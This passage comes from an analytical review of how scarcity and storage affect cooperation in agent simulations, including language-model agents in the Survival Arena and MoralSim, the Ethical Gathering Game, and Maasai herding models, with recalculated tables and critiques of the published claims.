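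Higher upkeep also affects when each type of agent dies. Suppose that every agent starts with 6 units and that upkeep is 2. A cooperator with a defecting partner dies after three rounds, whereas at an upkeep of 0.5 it would last twelve. After those three rounds, the defector has 12 units. If it then meets only other defectors, it loses one unit per round and dies in round 15. A count after five rounds would suggest that high upkeep favours defectors, but after twenty rounds only groups of cooperators would be left.

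Smaldino, Schank and McElreath (2013), in *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run*, simulated a spatial environment where agents need the benefits of cooperation to survive and reproduce. They varied the environmental cost of living and the cost of cooperating with a partner who doesn't reciprocate. In the short run, harsh conditions increased the defectors' advantage because a cooperator that lost resources to them was more likely to die. In the long run, the effect reversed because only groups with enough cooperators survived. They stress that the result depends on a variable population size and on where agents live. If defectors could always find new cooperators to exploit, their neighbours' deaths would do them little harm.

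A harsh environment can favour cooperation even where nobody gains by exploiting a partner. *Dying to cooperate* (2022) uses a Stag Hunt, in which hunting together brings the highest reward but an agent that tries it alone does badly. In the harshest environments, only cooperative foragers survive, because individual foraging doesn't bring in enough. In favourable environments, individual foragers do well enough, while cooperative foragers are penalised whenever they fail to coordinate. When agents can communicate their hunting intentions, most of this disadvantage disappears, and cooperative foragers win in almost every environment and payoff scenario.

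In the same work's experiment with people, participants favoured the high-risk, high-reward option when the environment was harsher and starvation was imminent. The energy-budget rule predicts the same choice for an animal that can't expect to reach its threshold with the safe option. In a Stag Hunt, the risky option is also the cooperative one, so the choice alone doesn't show whether a participant trusted the partner more or had less to lose.

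### Shortages that vary in place and time

Resource pressure can come from varying supply as well as from a steady upkeep cost. Delay and Piou (2019), in *Mutual aid*, point out that the cost of living in the simulation by Smaldino and colleagues was the same everywhere and that its games weren't directly based on a resource. Their own model is a variant of Sugarscape in which agents don't move. Each agent harvests the patches around it and grows or shrinks according to what it gets. Agents close enough together form a group, and each member puts part of any surplus into a common stock and draws on that stock when its own harvest is too small.

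Delay and Piou simulated 90 layouts of agents (random, regular and clustered), each with and without sharing, using several distributions of sugar and either steady or seasonal regrowth. Scarcity in space and in time both gave sharing groups an advantage over competing individuals, though group size limited it. Agents share based on their distance from their neighbours and never decide whether to do so. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of sharing under scarcity but doesn't test whether agents would choose to share.

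*Environmental stochasticity, resource heterogeneity, and the evolution of cooperation* varies rainfall and the distance between patches of resource. Cooperation is most likely to emerge when patches are far apart and rainfall is unpredictable. Non-cooperators quickly exhaust their own patch and often die on the way to the next one. Cooperators survive bad periods better because they both store and share, so their success can't be attributed to sharing alone.

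These results fit the random-forest ranking of Pereda and colleagues, in which the chance of finding food mattered more than the amount needed. Two environments can have the same average food supply and the same average amount needed, but differ in how often one agent goes hungry while another has food to spare.

### Learning predators that can starve

*A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Ritz, Ratke and colleagues, trains two predators to hunt in a simulated pool. The prey reproduce if no predator is near and the pool isn't full. The only reward is 10 for each catch, shared among the predators close to it. Each predator starts with a certain number of steps to live, and every catch adds more. A predator benefits from staying alive only because it can then catch more prey. Episodes last up to 3,000 steps, and each reported figure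 is an average over 20 trained models, each tested for 20 episodes.

The prosocial behaviour that Ritz and colleagues call herding is a form of restraint in which predators slow down when few prey are left and let them reproduce. In a demonstration with at most six prey, two predators couldn't catch anything at first, then caught every prey, and finally learned during training to leave about two alive. An episode counts as successful herding if it ends with between one and ten prey alive.

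Ritz and colleagues varied the initial survival time from 200 to 2,000 steps and started with ten, five or two prey. With two prey and little time, no herding appeared, because the predators had to eat immediately even if that left no prey to reproduce, but with two prey and plenty of time, herding was at its highest. The survival time that most favoured herding was different when there were more prey. An early death works like a low discount factor in this setting, since sparing a prey now has no value to a predator that won't live to catch its offspring.

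The predators can also hunt together. To encourage this, Ritz and colleagues made them slower than their prey and removed the walls of the pool, so that a single predator could no longer trap prey in a corner. They compared initial survival times of 1,500 and 500 steps. The table shows the results for runs that started with ten prey and used the smallest of the three distances within which a catch counts as shared. A catch is cooperative if both predators are nearby, and an episode fails if it has no successful herding.

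| Predator speed | Cooperative catches, 1,500 steps | Cooperative catches, 500 steps | Failed episodes, 1,500 steps | Failed episodes, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 91% | 100% | 6% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 44% | 54% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

The share of cooperative catches is slightly higher under greater starvation pressure, a difference that Ritz and colleagues consider negligible. For the slowest predators, though, it rises to 100 per cent while nearly all episodes fail. Few of these predators catch anything, but those that do are hunting in pairs, so a researcher who looked only at the share of cooperative catches would miss the failures.

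Ritz and colleagues attribute the failures to learning. A predator that dies after 500 steps has little time to discover how to catch prey, so it may never learn a behaviour that would have kept it alive. Evolved strategies don't have this problem, because an agent is born with its behaviour. In a learning simulation, a harsh setting can reduce cooperation by changing which behaviours benefit an agent or by leaving it less time to learn. Training agents under mild conditions and then testing them under harsh ones could separate the two effects.

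Scarcer prey didn't make the predators more aggressive either. Leibo and colleagues had found that learning agents attack each other more when resources are scarce, so Ritz and colleagues let their predators stun one another by colliding. The rate of stunning did not correlate significantly with the number of prey.

### The Survival Arena

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied upkeep directly in a world of language-model agents. The title refers to a psychological finding, based on 1908 experiments with mice, that performance is best under moderate stress. The world, called the Survival Arena, is a 9-by-9 grid with 16 agents, all run by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each turn, an agent gathers, moves, attacks, proposes a trade, rests or trains a skill. It then uses up food as upkeep and dies if it has none left. The prompt describes the agent's situation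 and available actions but gives no advice on strategy or cooperation.

Pasichnyk kept the supply constant and ran the arena for up to 60 turns at upkeeps of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A configuration error turned the planned run at 3 into a second run at 2. Completed trades rose from 11 and 12 in the two runs at an upkeep of 2 to 29 at an upkeep of 5, then fell to 8 at an upkeep of 7, a pattern Pasichnyk calls an inverted U. The rates per 100 actions in the table below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

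| Upkeep | Completed trades | Trade proposals per 100 actions | Completed trades per 100 actions | Attacks per 100 actions | Survivors | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 11.7 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 14.6 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 1 | 20 |

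The shape of the curve depends on whether one uses totals or shares of actions. At an upkeep of 7, the agents took only 201 actions before all but one were dead, compared with 648 in the first run at an upkeep of 2. They had far fewer opportunities to trade, so a low total doesn't show that they were less willing. Proposals made up a larger share of their actions than at any other upkeep level. Pasichnyk describes this share as rising steadily with pressure, but it falls between upkeeps of 5 and 6.

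Completed trades per action still peak at an upkeep of 5, but the decline after that is much smaller than the decline in the totals. At 7, agents completed trades more than twice as often per action as at 2. Their proposals also failed more often than at 5. The percentages imply that about 8 of 19 proposals succeeded at an upkeep of 7, compared with about 29 of 35 at 5. An upkeep of 7 may therefore have made agents keener to trade but less able to find a partner who would accept, or who had anything to offer.

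Each agent was most likely to attack at an upkeep of 5, which was also the level with the most trade. The total number of attacks fell almost continuously as upkeep rose, mostly because agents died sooner. Moderate scarcity seems to have increased both trade and attacks.

Trade also differs from giving because both sides can gain from exchanging food for tokens, the Survival Arena's second resource. Even a purely selfish agent therefore has a reason to propose a trade. Trade is prosocial in the broad sense, but the arena offers little evidence on whether scarcity makes agents give resources away.

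By a rough estimate, there was enough food for all 16 agents to survive only at the lowest upkeep, 2 units per turn. The eight food sites produce 24 units per turn in total. According to Pasichnyk, an agent at an upkeep of 5 can live for about 12 turns on what it starts with, which implies a starting store of about 60 units. If the agents gathered everything that grew, they would have roughly 2,400 units over 60 turns, including their starting stores. For all 16 to survive, they would need 1,920 units at an upkeep of 2, 3,840 at 4 and 4,800 at 5. Yet no more than four agents survived at an upkeep of 2. An overall food shortage can't explain those deaths, so the likely causes are fighting, uneven access and inefficient gathering.

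Trade in the Survival Arena thus peaks at an upkeep where most agents are bound to die, whereas organised sharing in Pereda and colleagues' model appears when supply is about sufficient. Deaths may explain part of the difference. In the Survival Arena, each death leaves more food for the rest, and at an upkeep of 5 the 24 units per turn can support four agents. Pereda and colleagues keep the population fixed, so starvation never reduces the number of agents who need food.

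The evidence for the inverted U is weak. Each upkeep level has only one run, except the lowest, 2, which has two, and the peak depends on a single run. The two runs at the lowest level produced similar counts, 11 and 12 trades, but they used the same random seed, the number from which the program generates its random events. At an upkeep of 2 and with the same number of resource sites, an earlier version of the arena produced 37 trades in one run and 4 in another. That difference is larger than the one between the peak of 29 and the low of 8.

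Pasichnyk also ran a wider sweep on the earlier version, with upkeeps from 0 to 15. The number of trades peaked at 6, at an upkeep of 4. But Pasichnyk notes that the sweep can't isolate the effect of upkeep, because most of the harsher settings also had fewer resource sites. In another experiment, agents competed to reproduce on a smaller grid at an upkeep of 2. The single run had no attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the main runs at that upkeep. Attacks can therefore vary widely at the same upkeep, though the cause is unclear here because several rules had changed at once.

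Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Anthropic has since released several generations of newer models. Pasichnyk lists more seeds and a comparison of models as the next steps. Until such runs provide more data, the 29 trades are a reason to test upkeeps around 5 again, but they don't establish an optimum.

### A survival condition switched on and off

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine language models in MoralSim, which uses two-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool. The models played the games with and without a minimum payoff for survival. When there is a minimum, the prompt states that an agent that earns less than 20 in any month goes bankrupt, which ends the run. Agents can't carry over earnings from earlier months.

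Each game comes in a neutral version and in three versions where cooperating is the ethical choice: reporting earnings honestly to a business partner, respecting users' privacy, or making a product environmentally safe. The scripted opponent either always cooperates or always defects. With the survival condition on or off, this makes 32 configurations, and Backmann and colleagues ran each one five times per model.

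The next table shows their published scores, averaged over all four versions and both opponents. The score is the percentage of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the percentage of its funds that it contributed.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, no threshold | Prisoner's Dilemma, threshold | Public goods, no threshold | Public goods, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 17 | 67 | 67 |
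| GPT-4o | 46 | 33 | 77 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54 | 49 | 84 | 75 |
| o3-mini | 30 | 11 | 75 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 23 | 64 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 5 | 52 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 13 | 26 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 29 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2 | 0 | 16 | 6 |

In Backmann and colleagues' detailed scores, the survival condition lowers the overall average of eight of the nine models, by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3's average rises from 18.0 to 18.9 per cent, although the paper says that the condition lowers the scores of all models. Under the condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperates a third as often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hardly changes in the public goods game, while o3-mini becomes much less cooperative in both. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 cooperate so rarely in the Prisoner's Dilemma without the condition that it could hardly reduce their scores further.

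Backmann and colleagues also used a random forest to estimate how much each feature of the setting contributed to a model's score. The importance of the survival condition was clearly above zero only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and for all three the type of game mattered more.

Judging by the payoffs, the models often seem to have responded to the mention of bankruptcy rather than to a real risk of it. In the environmental version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two companies compete for a number of customers that changes every month. With 88 customers, each company gets 44 if both cooperate, while a company that cooperates when its rival defects gets a quarter, or 22. Cooperating leads to bankruptcy only if the rival defects in a month with fewer than 80 customers, or if there are fewer than 40 customers, whatever the rival does.

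An agent can usually cooperate safely with a rival that always cooperates. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average cooperation fell most against this rival, from 79 to 27 per cent, and from 100 to 2 per cent in the privacy version. The model wasn't told that the rival would always cooperate, so some caution at the start was reasonable. But it was shown the rival's choice after every round, and that record gave less and less reason to expect a betrayal.

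Other models kept cooperating when it could bankrupt them. Backmann and colleagues looked at rounds in which at least one available action would have led to bankruptcy. GPT-4o stayed above the threshold in all of these rounds in the neutral versions, but in only 54 per cent when cooperation was the ethical choice. Qwen3 always stayed above the threshold and had the lowest cooperation score of the nine models.

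In the three ethical versions of the public goods game, the players divide the pool equally, but it doesn't grow first as it would in a standard game. If one player pays in 93 and the other pays nothing, each receives 46.5. Two players with equal funds end up with the same amount whether both contribute everything or nothing, so in money terms this isn't a social dilemma. The scores therefore measure willingness to transfer money under an ethical rule, and the survival condition moderately reduces that willingness for most models.

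### Why both claims about scarcity can be right

Scarcity can promote or destroy cooperation, depending on which behaviour protects an agent when the cost of survival rises. In the simulation by Smaldino, Schank and McElreath, agents can't live without the benefits of cooperation, so a higher cost of living eventually removes groups that cooperate too little. In MoralSim, an agent's survival depends only on its payoff in the current month, which cooperating can't raise, so the survival threshold can only give it a reason to cooperate less. MoralSim's scripted opponents also never return a favour, whereas a gift in the Energy Society can revive an agent that may help the giver later.

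Two researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about scarcity from the same model if they start at different levels. In the model of Pereda and colleagues with p at 0.5, raising the amount needed from 0.2 to 0.5 moves the population from aimless drift towards organised sharing. A further increase of the same size, from 0.5 to 0.8, moves it towards instability and low giving.

The simulations that include starvation agree most when survival is hardest. Under extreme pressure they break down in different ways: strategies become unstable, predators die before they learn to hunt, or the game ends after 20 turns. When survival is easier, the results depend more on the type of agent. Evolved agents drift because selection is weak, whereas learning predators with plenty of time and few prey show the most restraint.

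Results can also reverse depending on when they are measured, because defectors gain from hardship until the cooperators they exploit are gone. Any claim about scarcity therefore needs runs long enough for the slowest deaths to occur, and at least three levels of upkeep, including one too high for everyone to survive. It also needs both totals and rates per living agent, because in the Survival Arena the highest upkeep had the fewest completed trades but the highest rate of proposals.

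## Does more storage make agents share more?

In the two-agent model, one unit of private storage gave the lucky agent a reason to keep its spare food. A shared store could instead encourage sharing, because food that one agent puts in can feed another later. In the Ethical Gathering Game, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried three sizes of shared store and kept the agents' needs the same. They also rewarded agents for donating, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the store's size.

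### The rules of the Ethical Gathering Game

Two agents move around a 4 by 3 grid and collect apples by stepping onto one of the three cells where apples grow. An empty apple cell has a 5 per cent chance per step of growing a new apple, unless an agent is standing on it. Apples grow back even after the agents have emptied all three cells, so the supply can't collapse. When both agents step onto the same apple, Agent 2 always gets it.

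In each step, an agent can move, stay where it is, donate one apple to a donation box or take one out. The box holds 1, 5 or 15 apples, depending on the version, and an agent that tries to donate to a full box keeps its apple. There is no limit on how many apples an agent can hold. Both agents start with none and need ten to survive, but they never eat any. An agent with fewer than ten stays in the game but loses a point each step.

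Each agent receives two kinds of reward. Individual rewards concern its own survival, and ethical rewards represent beneficence, the moral value of acting to benefit others.

| Event | Reward | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A step with fewer than ten apples | −1 | Individual |
| Gathering an apple | +1 | Individual |
| Donating an apple | −1 | Individual |
| Trying to take from the box with ten or more apples | −1 | Ethical |
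| Donating with more than ten apples while the box has room | +0.7 | Ethical |

An ordinary learning agent can maximise only one number, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues multiply the ethical rewards by an ethical weight, w, and add them to the individual rewards. They call this an ethical embedding.

Suppose that an agent has more than ten apples, there are none nearby, and the box is neither empty nor full. Its immediate reward for each action is then:

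| Action | Immediate reward |
|---|---|
| Donate | 0.7w − 1 |
| Take from the box | −w |
| Anything else | 0 |

The other agent's action doesn't affect these rewards. Donating gives an immediate net gain only if 0.7w is greater than 1, which requires a weight above about 1.43. At a weight of 1, a donor would lose 0.3 points per apple. The entry for taking omits any reward for obtaining the apple, although the paper mentions one elsewhere. If taking also earned +1, the taker would still lose points at any weight above 1.

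### Finding the ethical weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight that works, because too large a weight could make agents neglect their own goals. They start by computing the behaviour they want the agents to learn. For each agent in turn, they assume the other stands still and find the policy that earns the most ethical reward. If several policies tie, they choose the one with the most individual reward. An agent following the resulting policy gathers apples until it has ten, taking some from the box if necessary. It then donates its surplus until the box is full, then gathers for itself again.

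The next step is to find out how large w must be for an agent to prefer this policy when the other agent already follows it. Let V₀ be the individual reward that a policy collects over time and Vₑ the ethical reward. The policy's total value is V₀ + wVₑ, which is a straight line when plotted against w. A selfish policy has the higher value at w = 0, but the value of the ethical policy rises faster. The two lines cross at

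w = (V₀ of the selfish policy − V₀ of the ethical policy) / (Vₑ of the ethical policy − Vₑ of the selfish policy).

The algorithm compares an agent's ethical policy with every other policy that is best at some weight. With a box that holds five apples, Agent 1 needs a weight of 2.6 and Agent 2 a weight of 1.6. The algorithm gives both agents 2.6, because at any lower weight Agent 1 would do better by behaving selfishly. The same procedure gives 2.2 for the smallest box and 1.9 for the largest.

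At these weights, a donation immediately gains an agent 0.54 points with a box of 1 apple, 0.82 with a box of 5 and 0.33 with a box of 15. All three weights are well above 1.43, probably because an agent can't gather in the step it spends donating. Agent 1 loses more from a delay because its rival wins every contested apple, which would explain why it needs the larger incentive. The weights don't rise or fall steadily with box size.

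### Survival at three box sizes

The agents learned by Q-learning, a method in which each agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state. To keep the table small, an agent sees only whether it has no apples, too few, exactly ten or more than ten, and similarly broad categories for the contents of the box. Training lasted 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then tested the agents in 50 runs of 400 steps for each box size, and did the same with agents that had learned from individual rewards alone.

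| Version | Ethical weight | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples in the box | Both survive | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | None | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The apple counts are averages at the end of a run. The Gini coefficient is twice the one defined earlier, because it is adjusted for small groups so that its maximum is 1. For two agents, it is the difference between their holdings divided by their sum, so the first row gives (34.5 − 8.5)/43, or 0.60.

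Both agents survived in every run with an ethical reward, whatever the size of the box. Even a box that held one apple was enough, because Agent 2 could refill it after Agent 1 emptied it. Agent 1 also needed little help, since without donations it ended only 1.5 apples short on average.

Agents without the ethical reward left the box empty. A donor lost a point and gained nothing, since it got no reward for the other agent's survival. A larger box wouldn't have changed that, though the comparison covers only one version without ethical rewards. The experiment therefore can't show that storage makes agents willing to give, only what a shared store can do once the designer has made giving worthwhile.

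A further test supports this reading. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained agents that ranked the two kinds of reward instead of adding them up. The box could hold five apples. When the ethical reward came first, both agents survived and filled the box, although Agent 2 ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. When the individual reward came first, the agents didn't use the box and only Agent 2 survived. The box and the rewards were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the agents' priorities.

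### Who gets the extra apples?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that a larger donation box reduces inequality, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.28 to 0.08. But Agent 1, the weaker gatherer, ends with fewer apples when the box is largest (12.4) than when it is smallest (15.5). Agent 2 also ends with 12.9 fewer, while the box holds 13.9 more. The agents become more equal mainly because apples stay in the box, where the Gini coefficient doesn't count them.

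The apples in the box are of little use to either agent. Both agents have at least ten by then and are penalised for taking more, and because nobody eats, neither will ever need the reserve. If each agent owned half the box, Agent 1 would have about 20 apples with the largest box and 16 with the smallest, but the extra apples would do it little good.

A larger box leads to more giving because agents earn a reward for each donation until the box is full, even if nobody needs the apples any more. In the published example of a single run with the largest box, Agent 1 took its last apple at step 197, but Agent 2 kept donating until step 292. Agent 1 also donated at steps 220 and 267. In the example with the smallest box, the last withdrawal came at step 183 and Agent 2's donations ended at step 190.

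Stored apples would be valuable if the agents had to eat regularly. If each agent needed one apple every 20 steps, for example, the two would need 40 apples over a run, about as many as grow. A full box of 15 could then feed both for 150 steps without a harvest, while a box that holds one apple could feed one of them for 20. Capacity might affect survival in such a game, but the published version doesn't require agents to eat, so it can't show this effect.

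### How much depends on the threshold?

The survival threshold stayed at ten apples throughout, so the experiment did not test how need and storage interact. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate that about 40 apples grow in a run, the midpoint between 60 if the apple cells are always empty and free and 20 if each agent stands on one the whole time. Their results support the estimate, with average totals between 41.5 and 44 apples, including the three present at the start. Two agents need 20 apples to survive, so the supply is about twice the need.

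This threshold is close to the point where small gifts matter most. At a threshold of five, Agent 1 would usually survive without help, since it gathered 8.5 apples on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Above about 21, the average run wouldn't have enough apples for both agents, however they were divided. The survival figures of 40 and 100 per cent therefore apply to one moderate level of need in a world with plenty of food.

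The threshold may also affect the agents less than the word "survival" suggests. In the published examples, Agent 2 took roughly 100 steps to reach ten apples. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward only 20 steps away is worth about 1 per cent of an immediate one. At the start of a run, reaching the threshold can therefore hardly motivate an agent to gather apples, so the reward of +1 per apple must be its main motive. Later, the threshold mainly determines when the agent can earn rewards for donating.

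### Does the size of the donation reward matter?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that their choice of 0.7 as the donation reward is arbitrary, and that their method would lead to exactly the same ethical behaviour if the reward were 2.34. They base this on their Theorem 3, which states that multiplying the donation reward and the penalty by any two positive numbers does not change the behaviour that the agents have an incentive to learn.

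A cycle of taking and donating shows that this isn't true of their game. Suppose the box is full and an agent has ten or more apples. The agent loses 1 ethical point for taking an apple from the box, then earns the donation reward for putting it back. Each cycle yields a net 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 points if the reward is 0.7, but 2.34 − 1 = 1.34 points if the reward is 2.34, and the agent can repeat the cycle until the run ends.

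Discounting the second step by 0.8 changes the totals to −0.44 and 0.87 but not their signs. The method first finds the policy with the most ethical reward. At 2.34, that policy would include cycling, so the method would treat cycling as the ethical target and compute a weight that makes agents learn it. The agents would repeatedly take and return the same apple without helping anyone, and each return would be counted as a new donation.

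The theorem doesn't apply because it requires a policy that gets the best possible result on both ethical rewards at once. No such policy exists, because an agent collects the most donation rewards by cycling but avoids penalties only by never taking an apple it doesn't need. The published results aren't affected, since cycling loses points at a donation reward of 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.8, cycling would gain ethical points once the donation reward exceeded 1.25.

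### Five agents and one box

*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger version of the game. Five agents live on a 16-by-32 grid, and each can see only a 9-by-9 area. Agents 3 and 5 always gather apples successfully, while the other three often fail, and the apple is then lost. An agent needs 15 apples to survive, and the box holds ten. The ethical rewards are still +0.7 and −1, and the paper specifies that apples from the box earn the same +1 as apples from the ground.

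This version has far too many possible states for a table, so the agents use neural networks and the weight is approximate. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues first trained agents with a weight of 10, which makes ethical rewards dominate, and then with a weight of 0. For each agent, they calculated the weight at which the lines for these two outcomes cross. The highest was Agent 5's, at about 2.5, so they added a small margin and trained the agents again with a weight of 2.6. They stopped there because the efficient agents earned almost the same ethical rewards as at a weight of 10.

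The earlier game with a box for five apples had the same weight, but this is probably a coincidence. The 2023 method changed one agent's behaviour and kept the other's fixed, whereas the new method compares two societies that differ in the behaviour of all five agents. An agent might therefore still gain by acting selfishly on its own at a weight of 2.6. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the original's guarantees.

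All five agents survived in 0 per cent of test runs without an ethical reward and in 100 per cent with an ethical reward weight of 2.6. In 1,000 test runs of 500 steps each, no agent took an apple from the box when it already had enough. The next table shows the individual rewards per run and the average number of donations, calculated by dividing each agent's published ethical reward by 0.7.

| Agent | Gathers reliably? | Individual reward, no ethical reward | Individual reward, weight 2.6 | Donations per run, weight 2.6 |
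|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −498.9 | −294.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | No | −499.5 | −323.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | −92.8 | −124.6 | 29.9 |
| 4 | No | −498.6 | −262.0 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | −125.3 | −138.0 | 22.8 |

An agent that is below the threshold for all 500 steps loses 500 points and gains one for each apple. Without the ethical reward, the three weak agents must have got only about one apple each. With the reward, they reached 15 apples but still spent more than half of the run below the threshold. The two efficient agents lost about 44 points between them and the three weak agents gained more than 600, because an apple is worth far more to an agent that is still losing a point every step.

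The agents donated about 53 apples per run to a box that can hold only ten. The box was full at the end of 95 per cent of runs, so the weak agents must have taken out roughly 43 apples, nearly all of the 45 they needed. A store can pass on much more food than it can hold at once if the recipients keep taking food out. This may also be why a box for one apple was enough in the smaller game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested only one capacity, so their results don't show how small the box could be before five agents began to hinder each other.

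### Herds as private stores

A herding family's livestock is a private store that can grow but can also shrink suddenly through drought or disease. An agent-based simulation of Maasai herders in East Africa models need-based transfers, in which a herder in need asks a partner for animals and the partner gives what they can spare. The Maasai call this gift-giving relationship osotua, or "umbilical cord". The model sets a fixed minimum of 64 cattle for a herd to support a family.

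Each herder needs at least 64 cattle. If one herder has 90 and the partner has 50, the partner asks for 14. The giver keeps 76, and both herds are large enough. If the giver has only 70, it can spare 6, which would leave the partner at 56. The two herders have 120 cattle in total but need 128, so no division could save both.

The simulation compared pairs of herders under osotua rules with pairs that exchanged nothing and pairs that made transfers at random, about as often as in the osotua runs. Herds survived longest under the osotua rules. The number of transfers can't explain this advantage, which came from moving animals when one herder was in need and the other could spare them.

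Storage partly replaced sharing in the two-agent model, but here it also increases how much an owner can safely give. A herder with exactly 64 cattle can't safely give any away, while one with 100 can give 36. A larger herd also makes its owner less dependent on gifts. However, the simulated herders always follow the rule, so the model can't show whether owners of large herds would become less willing to give.

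Later versions compare osotua with esile, a Maasai form of debt in which herders keep accounts and must repay what they receive. In the example above, if the partner's herd had recovered to 66 when the 14 cattle fell due, repaying them would reduce it to 52, below the minimum again. In simulations of larger networks, need-based transfers were again associated with better survival than debts. Survival was also higher in larger networks and when misfortunes were less likely to hit many herders at once.

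The osotua simulation's fixed minimum is a simplification. mLab's *No Magic Number* (2017) describes an agent-based study of the widespread idea that households with fewer than a certain number of animals are unlikely to escape poverty. Its model uses values from the literature to examine how scale and chance affect family herds, and the title reflects doubts about a single threshold. The osotua simulation would treat a family with 63 cattle as in need but not one with 65, although their prospects are almost the same if the next year's births and losses are uncertain.

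### A common store with conditions

*Food for all* (Angourakis, Santos and colleagues, 2015) models households that choose between a private and a common store. Angourakis writes in *Exploración y modelización de patrones socioecológicos y tecnoculturales en sociedades preindustriales* that the model was inspired mainly by the work of the archaeologist Ian Kuijt, who considers food storage central to the process that led to the first farming communities.

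In each time step, conditions are good or bad at random, and every household obtains some amount of food, f. Its surplus is

s = f − S,

where S is the amount below which a household runs short. S is the same for all households, and they don't differ in their ability to obtain food. If s is positive, the household puts the surplus into the common store with probability p and otherwise keeps it in its own. If s is negative, it tries to make up the shortage from both stores, starting with one of them at random.

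A household can use the common store only if it has contributed often enough. During a generation of 50 time steps, the model tracks the fraction of times the household contributed when it had a surplus. This fraction must be at least ρ, a constant chosen by the researcher. If a household has contributed 8 of its 20 surpluses, the fraction is 0.4, so it has access when ρ is 0.3 but not when ρ is 0.5.

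At the end of each generation, households adjust p by reinforcement learning. A strategy becomes more likely if its results met the household's aspirations and less likely if they didn't. The designer adds no reward for contributing, so a household benefits from its contributions only through access to the common store. This makes the simulation a better test of willingness to share than the Ethical Gathering Game.

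Deposits have no upper limit in Angourakis and colleagues' model, so storage capacity does not vary. They vary how efficient the two stores are, how easily households can meet their needs without stored food, and how strict the access rule is. They find that cooperative storage emerges and lasts only if households depend substantially on stored food and face some outside pressure. Cooperative storage becomes the most successful strategy under environmental stress.

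A hypothetical example, not taken from the study, shows why dependence matters. Ten households each store one surplus unit, and then two of them fall short by four units each. With private stores, each of the two has one unit and still lacks three. A common store would hold ten units, enough to cover both shortages. Even if half of it spoiled, the two households would get 2.5 units each instead of one. But households would gain nothing from the common store if none ever fell short, or if private stores were large enough to cover every shortage.

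A moderately strict access rule works best. If ρ is 0, a household that never contributes can draw on the common store as freely as one that always contributes, and it keeps its own surplus as well. If ρ is 1, a single lapse excludes a household for the rest of the generation. A household that contributes nine times out of ten on average would then have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of still having access after ten surpluses. At a ρ of 0.5, the same household would almost certainly have access, and a household that lost access could earn it back.

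This arithmetic suggests how excessive control could undermine cooperation. Households that contribute most of the time would still lose their access, gain little from contributing, and learn to keep their surplus. Angourakis and colleagues conclude from the result that, historically, limited circles of mutual help came before common stores.

In the food-storage model, households can learn to contribute nothing, and a record of past contributions prevents them from living off the others' food. Herders in the osotua simulation do better when nobody keeps accounts. That appears to be the opposite result, but these herders can't learn to ask for animals they don't need or to refuse a request they could meet.

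## Which settings decide whether a common stock lasts?

A common stock regrows only from what agents leave, so they can destroy it by taking too much, unlike the apple supply in the Ethical Gathering Game. The amount they can take without destroying it depends on the regrowth rate. Whether a run counts as a collapse also depends on when the program checks the stock.

### The sustainable harvest

Suppose that a stock holds h units, the group takes x, and the rest is multiplied by g before the next round. If the stock stays below its capacity, the next round starts with g(h − x) units. The stock doesn't shrink as long as g(h − x) ≥ h, which means that the group can take at most

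x = h(1 − 1/g).

Piatti and colleagues use the same condition to define GovSim's "sustainability threshold". The next table applies the condition to a full stock of 100 shared by five agents. The last column shows how many rounds a stock of 25 takes to refill if no one harvests.

| Growth factor g | Sustainable harvest | Share per agent | Rounds to recover from 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 15 |
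| 1.25 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 2 |

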